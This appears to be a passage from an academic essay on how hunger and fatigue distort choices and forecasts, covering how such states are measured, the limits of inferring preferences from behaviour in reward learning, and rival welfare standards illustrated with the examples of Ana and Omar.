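Hunger doesn't always make choices worse. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, people who had fasted overnight did better than people who had eaten at a card game with uncertain payoffs. A modeller therefore can't discount all of a hungry person's choices by the same amount.

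### Fatigue and plans for work

When work is tiring, the plan a person makes while rested can be the mistaken one. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of a student with an exam the next day. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her. Studying gets more unpleasant as she tires, and after e hours its unpleasantness is e per hour. She should therefore stop after 3 hours, when the unpleasantness of continuing equals the benefit.

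Her α is 0.5. At the start of the day she isn't tired at all, so she expects studying to be only half as unpleasant as it will be, and plans to do 6 hours. After 2 hours she has cut the plan to 4 hours in total. She stops after 3 hours, which is the optimal amount.

| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 3 hours | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Keeps to the plan of 6 hours | 18 | 18 | 0 |

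She was right to stop after 3 hours, though someone who knew only that she had planned 6 might conclude that tiredness had made her stop too early. If she had bound herself to the plan, she would have gained nothing from the day. Kaufmann proves that a person with projection bias works the right amount on any single task if they can stop when they like, the work gets steadily harder, and each further hour brings the same benefit or less.

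Tired people also make mistakes, especially on long projects that bring a benefit only once finished. In Kaufmann's model, a person may start each morning intending to complete such a project, then decide each evening to drop it because they are tired and overestimate how hard tomorrow's work will feel. They can waste many days this way on a project they never finish.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, found evidence of both present bias and projection bias. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. They also chose 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after a batch of work than when asked before it, so fatigue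 had a small effect on their plans.

### Errors made in a cold state

People's judgements can be distorted when they are calm too, so a modeller cannot correct for visceral states just by ignoring what people choose when they are hungry, tired or in pain and asking them again later. When Ana is sated, she values the evening meal at 4.4 instead of 8, and the hour of hunger at 1.2 instead of 3. A modeller who used only her sated judgements would have her work through the evening, and would count less than half of the welfare she lost to hunger.

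Averaging her judgements of 4.4 and 8 gives 6.2, which is still too low. In the projection formula, the error disappears only when the person's present state matches their state at the time they are judging, so a hungry person is the best judge of a hungry evening. Being fed, rested and free of pain is also a bodily state, and it biases predictions about hunger just as hunger biases predictions about being full.

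Loewenstein's first proposition implies that hungry people overvalue food even when judging its present value, so the 8 used as Ana's true value in the projection formula may be too high. Suppose the meal is really worth 6 to her when she is hungry, although she acts as if it were worth 8. After lunch she will predict 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. Hunger then accounts for 2 of the 4.4-point gap between her two judgements, and the lunch accounts for 2.4. A researcher who took her calm answer as vᵈ would attribute the whole gap to hunger. To separate the two errors, the researcher would need evidence beyond these two judgements.

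People are not much better at judging states they have already been through. Loewenstein cites a study by Morley (1993), who asked people to recall a painful event. 41% couldn't remember the sensation at all, and nobody felt the pain again while recalling it. Forgetting how a state felt can make people unfair to their earlier selves. Irena Scherbakowa interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror. She noticed that some of those who had betrayed friends after being kept awake or forced to stand for hours were still haunted by it years later. Loewenstein suggests that they could no longer understand why such seemingly mild methods had broken them.

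Calm people can underestimate suffering, but they tend to overestimate it when a condition lasts, because they don't foresee how far they will adapt. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people predicted that life on long-term kidney dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Patients may use the scale differently, but in later research the gap grew when researchers made the scale more precise. Raising every calm estimate of suffering by the same proportion would therefore make a model more accurate about short-term hunger but less accurate about dialysis.

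## Measuring bodily states and separating them from preferences

A modeller who wants to correct a hungry person's choices or a sated person's forecasts has to know how hungry the person was at the time. Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a proxy for hunger. Other researchers count hours without food, ask people to rate their hunger, or test blood and saliva. These measures agree only loosely, so the choice between them matters. The direct cost k(a) depends on how hunger feels, while the value of a meal, v(x, a), may depend more on what the body lacks.

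### Fasting hours and hunger ratings

Hours without food are easy to count, and an experimenter can set the number in advance. In *Gambling on an empty stomach* (2023), van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar tested 32 people twice, once after about 14 hours without food and once soon after a full breakfast. Hunger ratings taken at the start and end of each session hardly changed when people had fasted but rose when they had eaten, so the label "sated" became less accurate as the session went on.

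Time since eating also doesn't capture differences between people and between meals. Swami, Hochstöger and colleagues (2022), in *Hangry in the field*, asked people how long ago they had eaten and how hungry they were. Adjusted for sleep, the correlation between the two answers was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

To get hunger ratings, researchers usually ask people to mark a line running from "not at all hungry" to "very hungry" and score the mark from 0 to 100. The same person can give different ratings under the same conditions. *Ingestive Behavior and Precision Nutrition* collects estimates of how far apart two such ratings may typically fall. For fasting people, the margin is 24 to 30 points within a day and about 29 to 52 points across two days, so a single rating of 60 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday is weak evidence that the person was hungrier on Monday. Whole-day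 averages are much steadier, with a margin of 10 to 16 points, but they smooth out the rise and fall of hunger that a model of visceral states needs. Averaging many ratings made at noon would be better.

Ratings also lack a common unit. Ana may rate her hunger at 70 when someone equally hungry would rate it at 50. A rating of 80 also may not mean twice as much hunger as a rating of 40, so a modeller can't simply double k when the rating doubles.

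Many researchers now send prompts to people's phones so that participants rate their state as they feel it rather than from memory. *Development of an ecological momentary assessment scale for appetite* tested one such questionnaire and found that average hunger scores fell from 62.5 before meals to 25.7 after them, as they should if the scale is valid. Answers to the craving questions were less consistent with each other than answers to the hunger questions, and for at least one participant they were hardly consistent at all. The prompts may also alter what they measure. *The Effect of Hunger on the Likelihood of Glucose Excursions in Adults* lists as a limitation that repeated questions may have made people more aware of their hunger.

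### Hormones and saliva

The stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite. *Endogenous Ghrelin Levels and Perception of Hunger* (Anderson, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies with 1,799 participants and found a correlation of 0.43 between ghrelin in the blood and felt hunger. For acylated ghrelin, the form known to promote appetite, the correlation was 0.60. Squaring these correlations shows that ghrelin accounts for 18% of the variation in felt hunger and acylated ghrelin for 36%.

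Even these figures may be too high. Most of the trials were small, and the typical one had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect. Anderson and colleagues expected about 34 statistically significant results from trials of this size and found 51, which suggests some researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

The relationship also varies with the person and the setting. In *Differential Gastric Motility, Gut Hormone, and Appetite Changes Following A Mixed Meal*, acylated ghrelin rose with hunger in healthy people but was not significantly related to it in people with obesity. In *The effects of exercise and ambient temperature on dietary intake, appetite sensation*, the correlation was only 0.07 across 447 pairs of readings.

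Another gut hormone, GLP-1, normally reduces appetite, and in the exercise study people with more of it were less hungry. But *Effects of Breakfasts with Different Carbohydrate Contents and Glycemic Index Values* reports that people with more GLP-1 four hours after breakfast had been hungrier over those hours. A modeller who used GLP-1 to measure hunger could therefore mistake hungrier people for less hungry ones.

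In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018) argue for measuring hunger from saliva, which doesn't require drawing blood. Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, and amylase levels rise after a meal. They analysed data from 46 students who fasted for 12 hours before each of two morning laboratory visits and were given breakfast at one of them. At each visit, the students gave saliva and rated their hunger on arrival and 75 minutes later, and made a series of choices in between. Amylase levels helped predict how hunger changed their choices between sure and risky payoffs, but the hunger ratings did not.

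This is some evidence that amylase is useful for predicting choices, but weaker evidence that it measures hunger. Amylase also follows a daily rhythm unrelated to food. It falls in the first hour after waking and then climbs until evening, so readings at noon and 6 p.m. could differ even if someone was equally hungry both times. A good predictor of choice helps with v(x, a) but may not help much with k(a), because a person can want food more without feeling worse.

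### Hunger and mood in daily life

To learn about k(a), researchers need to know how hungry people feel. Swami and colleagues sent participants, most of them women living in Austria, five prompts a day for three weeks. Each time, participants rated from 0 to 100 how hungry, irritable and angry they were and how pleasant they found their current state. When people were 50 points hungrier than usual for them, they were on average 8 points more irritable and 5 points angrier, and they rated their state 5 to 6 points less pleasant.

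These effects are real but modest. Swami and colleagues write that hunger explained 56% of the variance in irritability, but that figure includes stable differences between people unrelated to hunger. Hunger and the other factors they measured, including sex, age, weight and eating habits, together explained 19%. Only 64 of the 121 people who started the study completed it.

A larger study, *Associations between Hunger and Psychological Outcomes* (De Rivaz, Swendsen and colleagues, 2022), tested whether hunger predicts mood hours later. For a week, 748 adults in Lausanne rated their hunger and mood four times a day. Hungrier people were not sadder, more anxious or angrier four hours later, and they felt slightly more active and lively. Most people eat within four hours of getting hungry, so a bad mood could easily have started and ended between two prompts. The study therefore doesn't contradict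 the Austrian results, which concern hunger and mood at the same moment.

*Glucose levels are associated with mood* (Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether low blood sugar affects mood directly or only when people feel hungry. For four weeks, 90 healthy young adults wore a sensor on the upper arm that measured their glucose throughout the day. Up to twice a day, they rated how happy, sad, hungry and full they were. Subtracting sadness from happiness gave a mood score between −100 and 100, and subtracting fullness from hunger gave a hunger score on the same scale. The researchers matched each of the 4,299 sets of ratings with a glucose reading from five to ten minutes later, because glucose takes a few minutes to pass from the blood into the fluid around the sensor.

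The table shows how much mood changed, in points, when glucose or hunger rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation).

| What the analysis included | Effect of more glucose | Effect of more hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +1.1 | |
| Hunger | | −3.1 |
| Both | +0.4 (not significant) | −3.0 |

Kaduk and colleagues found that people with more glucose were slightly happier, mostly because they felt less hungry. Among people who felt equally hungry, glucose made no detectable difference to mood. Felt hunger accounted for an estimated two thirds or so of the link, but the link was so small that this share is very uncertain.

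They conclude that people's mood falls when they consciously sense hunger, not because of low glucose as such. The results fit this account but don't prove it. People rated their hunger and mood at the same time, so a bad mood may have led some to give higher hunger ratings. The ratings may also have reflected hormones and other bodily signals that a glucose sensor doesn't measure. Still, this is the best evidence here for measuring k(a) by felt hunger rather than by glucose.

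The glucose readings had a statistically significant association with happiness but not with sadness. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that being fed may add something pleasant beyond relief from hunger, which would count against Fehige's view that satisfying an appetite only removes something bad. But this support is weak because the two associations were of similar size.

None of these effects is k(a), the direct cost of hunger. That cost compares a hungry hour with a sated one in which the person does the same thing, but the participants were doing different things when they were hungry and when they were full. At noon, many were probably at work, and some were looking forward to lunch. A better test would have people rate how pleasant the same desk work is on several mornings, some with breakfast and some without.

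### Tiredness and time diaries

The difference between felt and measured states can be larger for fatigue. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and struggling to stay awake). In the psychomotor vigilance task, a common reaction-time test, people spend ten minutes responding to a signal each time it appears. Researchers count the lapses, usually responses slower than half a second.

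Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited people to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their lapses in attention kept increasing until they performed about as badly as people do after one or two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then largely levelled off. A hedonist would use the ratings to estimate k(a), since people who don't feel much sleepier aren't suffering much more. But an hour of driving or careful work is worth less to someone who keeps missing signals, and that loss belongs in v(x, a). A model that relied only on the ratings would omit most of that loss.

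Some time-use surveys measure tiredness. The well-being module of the American Time Use Survey, for example, asks people how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they felt during three of the previous day's activities. But a welfare measure based on such ratings may still not count tiredness as a loss. In *National Time Accounting*, the economist Alan Krueger and colleagues (2009) summarised similar ratings with a "U-index", the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. They classified a period as unpleasant if a person rated sadness, stress or pain higher than happiness. They didn't include tiredness, so the index would record no unpleasant time for a parent who was cheerful but exhausted all evening.

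Wearable devices can record heart rate, skin conductance and movement without interrupting anyone, and EEG sensors on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these signals are hard to control and therefore hard to fake. It also notes that researchers still don't know how well an EEG model trained with one set of devices and tasks will work with another. Ordinary hunger may be especially hard to detect with these sensors, because heart rate and skin conductance respond strongly to arousal, and Swami and colleagues found no clear relationship between hunger and how aroused people felt.

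### From choices to values

Suppose a researcher has Ana's choices and wants to know what the meal is worth to her. Most reward-learning methods use the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, to relate value to choice. If x is worth v(x) and y is worth v(y), the probability that the person chooses x is

P(x) = exp(v(x)/τ) / [exp(v(x)/τ) + exp(v(y)/τ)].

The number τ determines how random the choices are. If it is close to zero, the person almost always picks the better option, and if it is very large, the person might as well toss a coin. Solving for the values gives

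v(x) − v(y) = τ ln[P(x)/P(y)],

so the researcher can turn the share of times that Ana picks each option into a difference in value.

When τ is 1, the rule gives the figures used earlier for Ana, who chooses the meal 95% of the time when hungry and 5% when sated. An observer who pooled 100 choices from each state would count 100 meals in 200 choices. Those are odds of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the observer would wrongly infer that Ana is indifferent.

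The error depends on when the observer watches Ana. If she made 160 of the 200 choices while hungry, she would choose the meal about 77% of the time, and the observer would infer that she prefers meals to work by 1.2. An AI assistant using this estimate would bring her food at two o'clock, when she would much rather work.

Ignoring hunger also makes Ana look careless. Suppose the observer goes back to equal numbers of hungry and sated choices and adds a bonus worth 3 to each hour of work. When Ana is hungry, the options are now equally good and she eats half the time. When she is sated, she almost never eats. Overall, the share of meals falls from 50% to 25%. For someone with a τ of 1 who was indifferent before the bonus, it would have fallen from 50% to 5%. The observer would therefore estimate Ana's τ at about 2.7 and conclude that the values of her options have little effect on her choices.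 Those values affect her choices as much as before, but they vary with her hunger, which the observer didn't record.

The observer can correct both mistakes by recording when Ana is hungry and analysing her hungry and sated choices separately. The meal turns out to be worth 3 more than work to her when she is hungry and 3 less when she is sated.

These are still only differences, so to get meal values of 8 and 2, the observer has to assume that an hour of work is worth 5 in both states. If work were worth 4 to her when hungry, the same choices would imply that the meal was worth 7. Money could serve as the fixed point instead, but only if hunger doesn't change what money is worth to her. k(a) also remains unknown, because it cancels out of every choice made within a single state.

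The correction also depends on accurate records of hunger. Suppose the observer mislabels one choice in five, recording Ana as hungry when she is sated or the reverse. Meals then make up 77% of the choices labelled "hungry", and the estimated advantage of the meal is 1.2 instead of 3. The estimated effect of hunger would be less than half its true size. Hunger ratings vary enough from day to day that errors of this size are quite possible.

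Hunger may change how people choose, as well as how much they value things. Van Swieten and colleagues had people choose between gambles for points exchangeable for money. When people had to learn the payoffs by trial and error, they took more risks with high payoffs than with low ones, and hunger weakened this tendency. Hunger had no such effect when the odds were written out. If a model let hunger affect only the value of food, its effect on the learned gambles would have to be treated as random error.

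### Learning a reward function for each state

In Appendix A.6, Carroll and colleagues extend the separate analysis of choices to the whole cognitive state θ. Researchers would group many people by cognitive state and estimate one reward function for each group. They would then use records of people over time to estimate how people move between states, such as how quickly they become hungry after breakfast.

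This requires researchers to observe θ, find different people in the same cognitive state, and have data on every state that matters. These conditions are hard to meet. Five levels each of hunger, fatigue, pain and mood already make 625 groups. Researchers who sorted people by these four states alone would average the preferences of hungry vegetarians with those of hungry meat-eaters. Sorting by tastes as well would fix that, but might leave only one person in each group.

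The closest earlier work Carroll and colleagues know of is their own simulated experiments from 2022. In those, they inferred θ from a person's history instead of observing it, so they had to assume that people follow the softmax rule.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, which can't rate their thirst. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed records of mice exploring a labyrinth, including thirsty mice that could find water there. They modelled reward as a weighted combination of several maps, each giving a value to every place in the maze, and let the weights change over time. Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, modelled behaviour as switching between reward functions and let rewards depend on what the animal had recently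 done.

Without measuring thirst, these methods can detect a change in what an animal is pursuing, but they can't identify the cause. If a mouse stops heading for the water, it may have drunk enough, be tired, or have become more interested in something else. We can predict the mouse's route without knowing which of these happened, but we need to know in order to judge how well the mouse is doing.

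### Why behaviour cannot separate value from error

Even a perfect record of Ana's hunger would not show whether the meal is really worth 8 to her or whether hunger makes her overrate it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule for turning rewards into behaviour. A rational planner chooses whatever has the highest reward, and other planners make mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

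For Ana's choices when hungry, the possibilities include these:

| Meal is really worth | Work is really worth | How she chooses | Share of meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | By the softmax rule | 95% |
| 6 | 5 | Hunger makes her overrate the meal by 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 5 | Hunger makes her overrate the meal by 4 | 95% |
| 2 | 5 | She tends to pick the worse option | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | She eats out of habit | 95% |

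More observations of the same kind won't help, because each of these accounts can be adjusted to fit them.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that a woman eats lunch because she is trying to make herself worse off. With a few extra lines of code, a programmer can convert any sensible account that reproduces a person's behaviour into a perfectly rational planner with rewards chosen to fit, a planner that always seeks the worst outcome with those rewards reversed, or a fixed habit with no rewards at all. The absurd accounts are therefore never much more complicated than the sensible one. They may well be simpler, because real human biases take a lot of describing.

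It may still be possible to know what is good for Ana, but such knowledge has to rest partly on assumptions that her behaviour can't test. Some of these are easy to make. Anyone who knows her will reject the idea that she wants to be worse off, and can probably rule out pure habit by asking her. But it is believable that the meal is worth 8, 6 or 4 to her, and if it is worth 4, she ought to be working.

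Carroll and colleagues cite this result in arguing that researchers will not be able to learn a person's "true reward function", if there is one. In their view, doing so would require either a full model of human error or people who answer without error. They doubt that anyone can write such a model by hand, since even the widely used softmax rule clearly misdescribes people. Learning errors and rewards together has also proved difficult.

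### Assumptions about temptation

Researchers can still make progress by assuming that errors take a particular form. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers people who hold false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. In one example, a person who seems to be heading for a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A method that assumed no errors would infer that the person preferred doughnuts. The paper's method can also explain the choice as a lapse by someone who prefers the café but gives too much weight to whatever is close. If someone else takes a long detour around the doughnut shop, the method can infer that they expected to be tempted.

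These inferences depend on assumptions about the shape of the discount curve, whether people foresee their lapses, and which preferences are likely in the first place. The model also omits hunger, so if the person went into the shop because they had missed lunch, the method would have to attribute the choice to how close the doughnuts were or how much the person liked them.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead models a choice as the result of a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function and discount rate. The paper's example is a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie.

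| | Doughnut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for system 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for system 2 | −1 | 1 |

The dieter picks the option with the highest system 2 reward after subtracting the effort of self-control, which is ψ times the system 1 reward given up. The smoothie scores 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2. Choosing the smoothie for tomorrow takes less self-control, because system 1 discounts the future more heavily than system 2 does. If a day's delay multiplies system 1's rewards by 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99, the dieter chooses the smoothie for tomorrow as long as ψ is below 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 will therefore order a smoothie for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today.

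Peysakhovich then simulated people like this walking around a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie. A standard method, based on a single rational chooser, gave the result that they liked doughnuts, because those who started near the doughnut ate it. An assistant using that result might offer them more. The two-system method correctly showed that only system 1 liked doughnuts, as long as the assumption about whether system 1 anticipates later self-control was right. When that assumption was wrong, the method gave the same incorrect result as the standard one in one case and ranked the snacks correctly in another.

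This test was favourable to the method because the simulated people followed the model exactly and the method was given their true discount rates. It shows that a researcher who knows the form of people's errors can correct for them, but it does not show that real people make errors of this form.

The method also can't show what is good for the dieter without the assumption that only system 2's rewards count, which Peysakhovich makes openly. This assumption is reasonable for a dieter but much less so for a hungry person. If a modeller treated Ana's hunger as part of system 1, the whole rise in the meal's value from 2 to 8 would count as temptation, and the model would imply that she should work through lunch. To avoid this, the modeller would have to put some of the rise into system 2's rewards and decide how much. Deliberate judgement can also be wrong, as it was for Kaufmann's student,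 who carefully planned in the morning to study twice as long as she should.

### What brain signals can add

Brain recordings might help to choose between models that predict the same choices. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, proves that, under some assumptions about measurement, recordings can separate two such models if they imply different brain signals for those choices. For example, a signal that normally follows value should grow when someone offers Ana a better lunch if she is weighing up her options, but not if she eats purely from habit.

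Zhu sets four conditions for drawing conclusions about welfare from such data:

- The signal must really measure what researchers take it to measure. It should do so across different tasks and people, and it shouldn't fit rival models equally well.
- Researchers must be able to identify the right model of how the person decides. If rival models have different implications for welfare, researchers have to rule them out or admit that they remain possible.
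- Researchers must state which standard of welfare they are using and defend it separately from the brain data.
- Anyone who wants to base a policy on the data must explain how officials would use it, whether it is fair to classify people in this way, and how they would handle privacy and uncertainty.

In Mamaligas and colleagues' study of hungry and thirsty mice, dopamine responses changed with the animals' needs, which partly meets the first condition. The responses don't meet the third, because nothing in the recordings shows that a larger response is better for the mouse. They also wouldn't be enough to put a number on k(a). If researchers assume only that a signal rises with value, they can use it to rank values but not to measure the distances between them.

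Zhu applies the conditions to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales according to the buyer's date of birth. The government assessed the law without using brain measurements. Teenagers who start smoking might be following a consistent plan or responding to cues against their own long-term interests, and their behaviour fits both explanations. Researchers could in principle use brain data to distinguish the two, but they can't do so with the existing studies, partly because these mostly record people looking at smoking cues, not deciding whether to buy cigarettes. Brain recordings also couldn't settle whether the government should judge the law by people's health or by what smokers choose.

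Zhu acknowledges that nobody has yet tried these conditions on a body of published research. The evidence linking dopamine to learning is also strongest in simple conditioning experiments, which are very different from decisions about whether to smoke or what to eat for lunch.

The most important limit is that brain signals in Zhu's model cannot show whether the value people act on matches their welfare. Zhu assumes that people learn from the value they act on, and the standard of welfare affects neither their choices nor their brain signals. If hunger leads Ana to treat a meal worth 6 as though it were worth 8, her brain signals will reflect the 8, just as they would if the meal really were worth 8.

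## Which state's judgement should count

Neither choices nor brain signals can show whether a hungry or tired person values things correctly, so a modeller needs another standard. An obvious one is the same person's judgement at another time, but judgements made at different times can conflict. Suppose Omar, an office worker, wakes up rested and decides he should go for a run at six that evening, even though he expects to be tired by then. At six he is tired and stays on the sofa. The next morning he wishes he had gone.

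| When Omar judges | Value of the run | Value of the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| That morning, rested | 6 | 2 |
| At six, tired | 1 | 5 |
| The next morning, rested | 7 | 2 |

All three rows are about the same two options, running while tired and resting while tired. Ana's judgements about eating when she is hungry don't conflict in this way.

### A calm and informed judge

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people act on from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice. He thought only true preferences should count.

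A diner with a nut allergy who orders a stew without knowing that it contains nuts gets what they wanted and is worse off. If ignorance can make a preference a bad guide to welfare, so can panic or exhaustion, which can stop people from using the facts they have. In a 1959 passage that Carroll and colleagues quote, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar judge, an ideal observer who is well informed, imaginative, impartial and "in a calm frame of mind and otherwise normal".

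This approach seems to favour the run, since Omar was rested and clear-headed when he planned it. But the judge must also know what it is like to run on tired legs, and people who feel fine often misjudge such things. If Omar had understood at breakfast how he would feel at six, he might have planned a walk.

The conditions may even conflict. A person may need to be somewhat exhausted to imagine exhaustion vividly enough, but then they are no longer in the ideal state for judging. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state in practice. They point out that Roderick Firth's 1952 version of the theory required the observer to be omniscient and "omnipercipient".

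Another problem, which Thoma (2020) raises in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, is that the idealised person may have different needs. If she had all publicly available information, she might no longer want to read or learn anything, but that wouldn't show whether reading is in her interest now. Similarly, a perfectly rested Omar wouldn't want to lie down, but this doesn't make rest worthless to him when he is tired.

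Defenders of the approach can reply that the ideal judge should choose on behalf of the tired Omar and take his tiredness into account. They can also say that a standard nobody can meet is still useful if people can get closer to it. For example, Omar could write down how he feels during each evening run and whether the run was worth it. After twenty runs, his judgement at breakfast would be much better informed and just as calm. I think this is a good answer for ordinary tiredness, which people can experience many times and compare. It helps less with a first labour, or any other state that a person can't experience in advance.

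### Adding up how the evening feels

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors proposed measuring welfare by adding up how outcomes feel from moment to moment, much as Bentham had suggested. They called how an outcome feels while it is happening its experienced utility, and distinguished this from its decision utility, which is the weight it has in a person's choices. Their measure doesn't rely on Omar's overall judgement at any time.

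Loewenstein and Ubel explain the appeal of measuring welfare by people's feelings. This can identify bad choices, unlike a measure based on choice, under which whatever people choose counts as best for them. Feelings also provide a common scale when people's preferences change, so an addict who is less happy than a non-addict can be counted as worse off, whatever the addict now prefers.

Suppose Omar would feel like this, on a scale where negative numbers are unpleasant:

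| | First hour | Each of the next three hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −3 | 4 | 9 |
| Sofa | 3 | 1 | 6 |

He should run, although he doesn't want to. If he were so tired that the hour of running would feel like −7, the run's total would fall to 5 and he should stay in. His reluctance is evidence about the first hour, but neither it nor his plan from the morning determines whether he should run.

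The main objection is that people care about more than how they feel. Loewenstein and Ubel report that many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys again, though their moods are close to normal. In another study they describe, people compared patients whose last month of life differed in things like how much pain they had or how much support their families got. The typical respondent would give up seven or eight months of healthy life to improve that one month. This trade makes little sense if the value of a life is the sum of its moments.

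In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman that supports the same conclusion. Joe is hungry in a cafeteria and can afford either cake or fruit. He is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks that these concerns matter more to Joe than the pleasure of the cake, and that Joe therefore truly prefers the fruit. A sum of Joe's feelings would include his later regret, but it would count his health only insofar as it affects how he feels.

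There is also a practical risk that economists who measure sensations will give too much weight to physical ones, such as hunger and fatigue, and too little to pride and shame, as Bernheim (2008) warns in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Omar can easily rate how heavy his legs feel, but he would find it harder to rate his satisfaction at having kept up his running through the winter, which may not come to mind on any particular evening.

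Failure to foresee how well they would adapt to illness doesn't seem to explain why people make these sacrifices, though a defender of experienced utility could argue that it does. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this explanation by asking people to think about how their feelings about past events had changed over time. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a further experiment, the same exercise had no significant effect on how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

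These objections matter less for a single evening. One run barely affects Omar's health or what he can do with his life, so the choice is mostly about how each evening would feel. The objections matter much more in deciding whether he should be a runner at all.

### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel tried to avoid any theory of what people really want or feel. They describe a choice by the options available and the "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a menu, that may affect the person's choice but that a planner should ignore when judging the result. In their framework, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

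The results depend on what counts as part of an option. Suppose Ana's options are simply "a meal" and "an hour of work", and her hunger is an ancillary condition. She chooses the meal at noon and the work at two o'clock. She chooses each over the other at some point, so neither is unambiguously better and we can't rank them.

If hunger is part of the option, then at noon she chooses between eating while hungry and working while hungry, and always eats. At two o'clock she chooses between eating and working while sated, and always works. Her choices no longer conflict, so we can rank the two options in each pair.

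Bernheim suggests deciding whether hunger is part of an option or an ancillary condition by asking what would change if a planner made the choice instead. If someone else orders Ana's lunch, she will still be hungry when she eats it, so her hunger at that time is part of the option. But her hunger when the lunch is ordered would no longer be the hunger of the person choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

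This works well when Ana chooses for the present. When she chooses in advance, her present state may affect her forecast. If the projection bias α is 0.6, as in the earlier example, she makes these choices:

| When she chooses | When the hour comes | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | Meal |
| Sated | Hungry | Work |
| Sated | Sated | Work |
| Hungry | Sated | Meal |

In the first two rows, she faces the same options, a meal or work while hungry, but makes opposite choices. The last two rows conflict in the same way, so we can't rank the meal and the work in either pair.

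Bernheim allows economists to discard a choice if they have evidence that the person misunderstood the facts, including by wrongly forecasting the consequences. This rule would remove the second and fourth rows and restore both rankings. With the smaller bias we estimated from the snack experiment in Amsterdam, Ana would choose correctly in all four rows, so economists would not have to discard any of her choices.

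Omar's conflicting choices are harder to reconcile. In the morning he chooses the run, and in the evening he chooses the sofa. He will be tired in the evening whichever he chooses. Unless one of these choices rests on a factual mistake, neither option is better for him by this standard, so a friend who pushes him towards either one hasn't made him better off.

Some economists favour the choice made in advance because it doesn't trigger the psychological processes that cause lapses of self-control. But it is also possible that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and are too intellectual about it beforehand. Bernheim thinks neither argument is obviously stronger. Asking Omar which of his choices he would rather follow doesn't resolve the conflict either, because he will be either rested or tired when he answers.

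An obvious weakness is that the framework gives no ranking in the cases where people want help. The condition is also very strict. If Omar chose the run on ninety-nine evenings and the sofa on one, and made no factual mistakes, the framework would still leave the two options unranked.

Bernheim replies that any criterion that ranks more options would have to overrule at least one of the person's choices, and that whoever overrules a choice should have to justify it. For example, Omar may stay in because he believes that evening runs keep him awake, when his sleep records show the opposite. We could then discard his refusal and judge the run better for him. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addiction. They cite evidence that drug use makes one of the brain's forecasting systems malfunction around cues linked to the drug, and conclude that choices made around those cues shouldn't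 guide policy. A modeller would need comparable evidence about tiredness to dismiss what tired people choose.

### Weighing successive selves

Another approach counts all of Omar's judgements. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a group of their past, present and future selves. Each self values the options, and the person should choose according to a weighted average of these values.

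Suppose Omar weights his judgement that morning at 0.3, his judgement at six at 0.5, and his judgement the next day at 0.2. The run scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.7 and the sofa scores 3.5, so he should go for the run. If he instead gives 0.6 to his judgement at six and 0.2 to each of the others, the run scores 3.2 and the sofa 3.8, so he should stay in.

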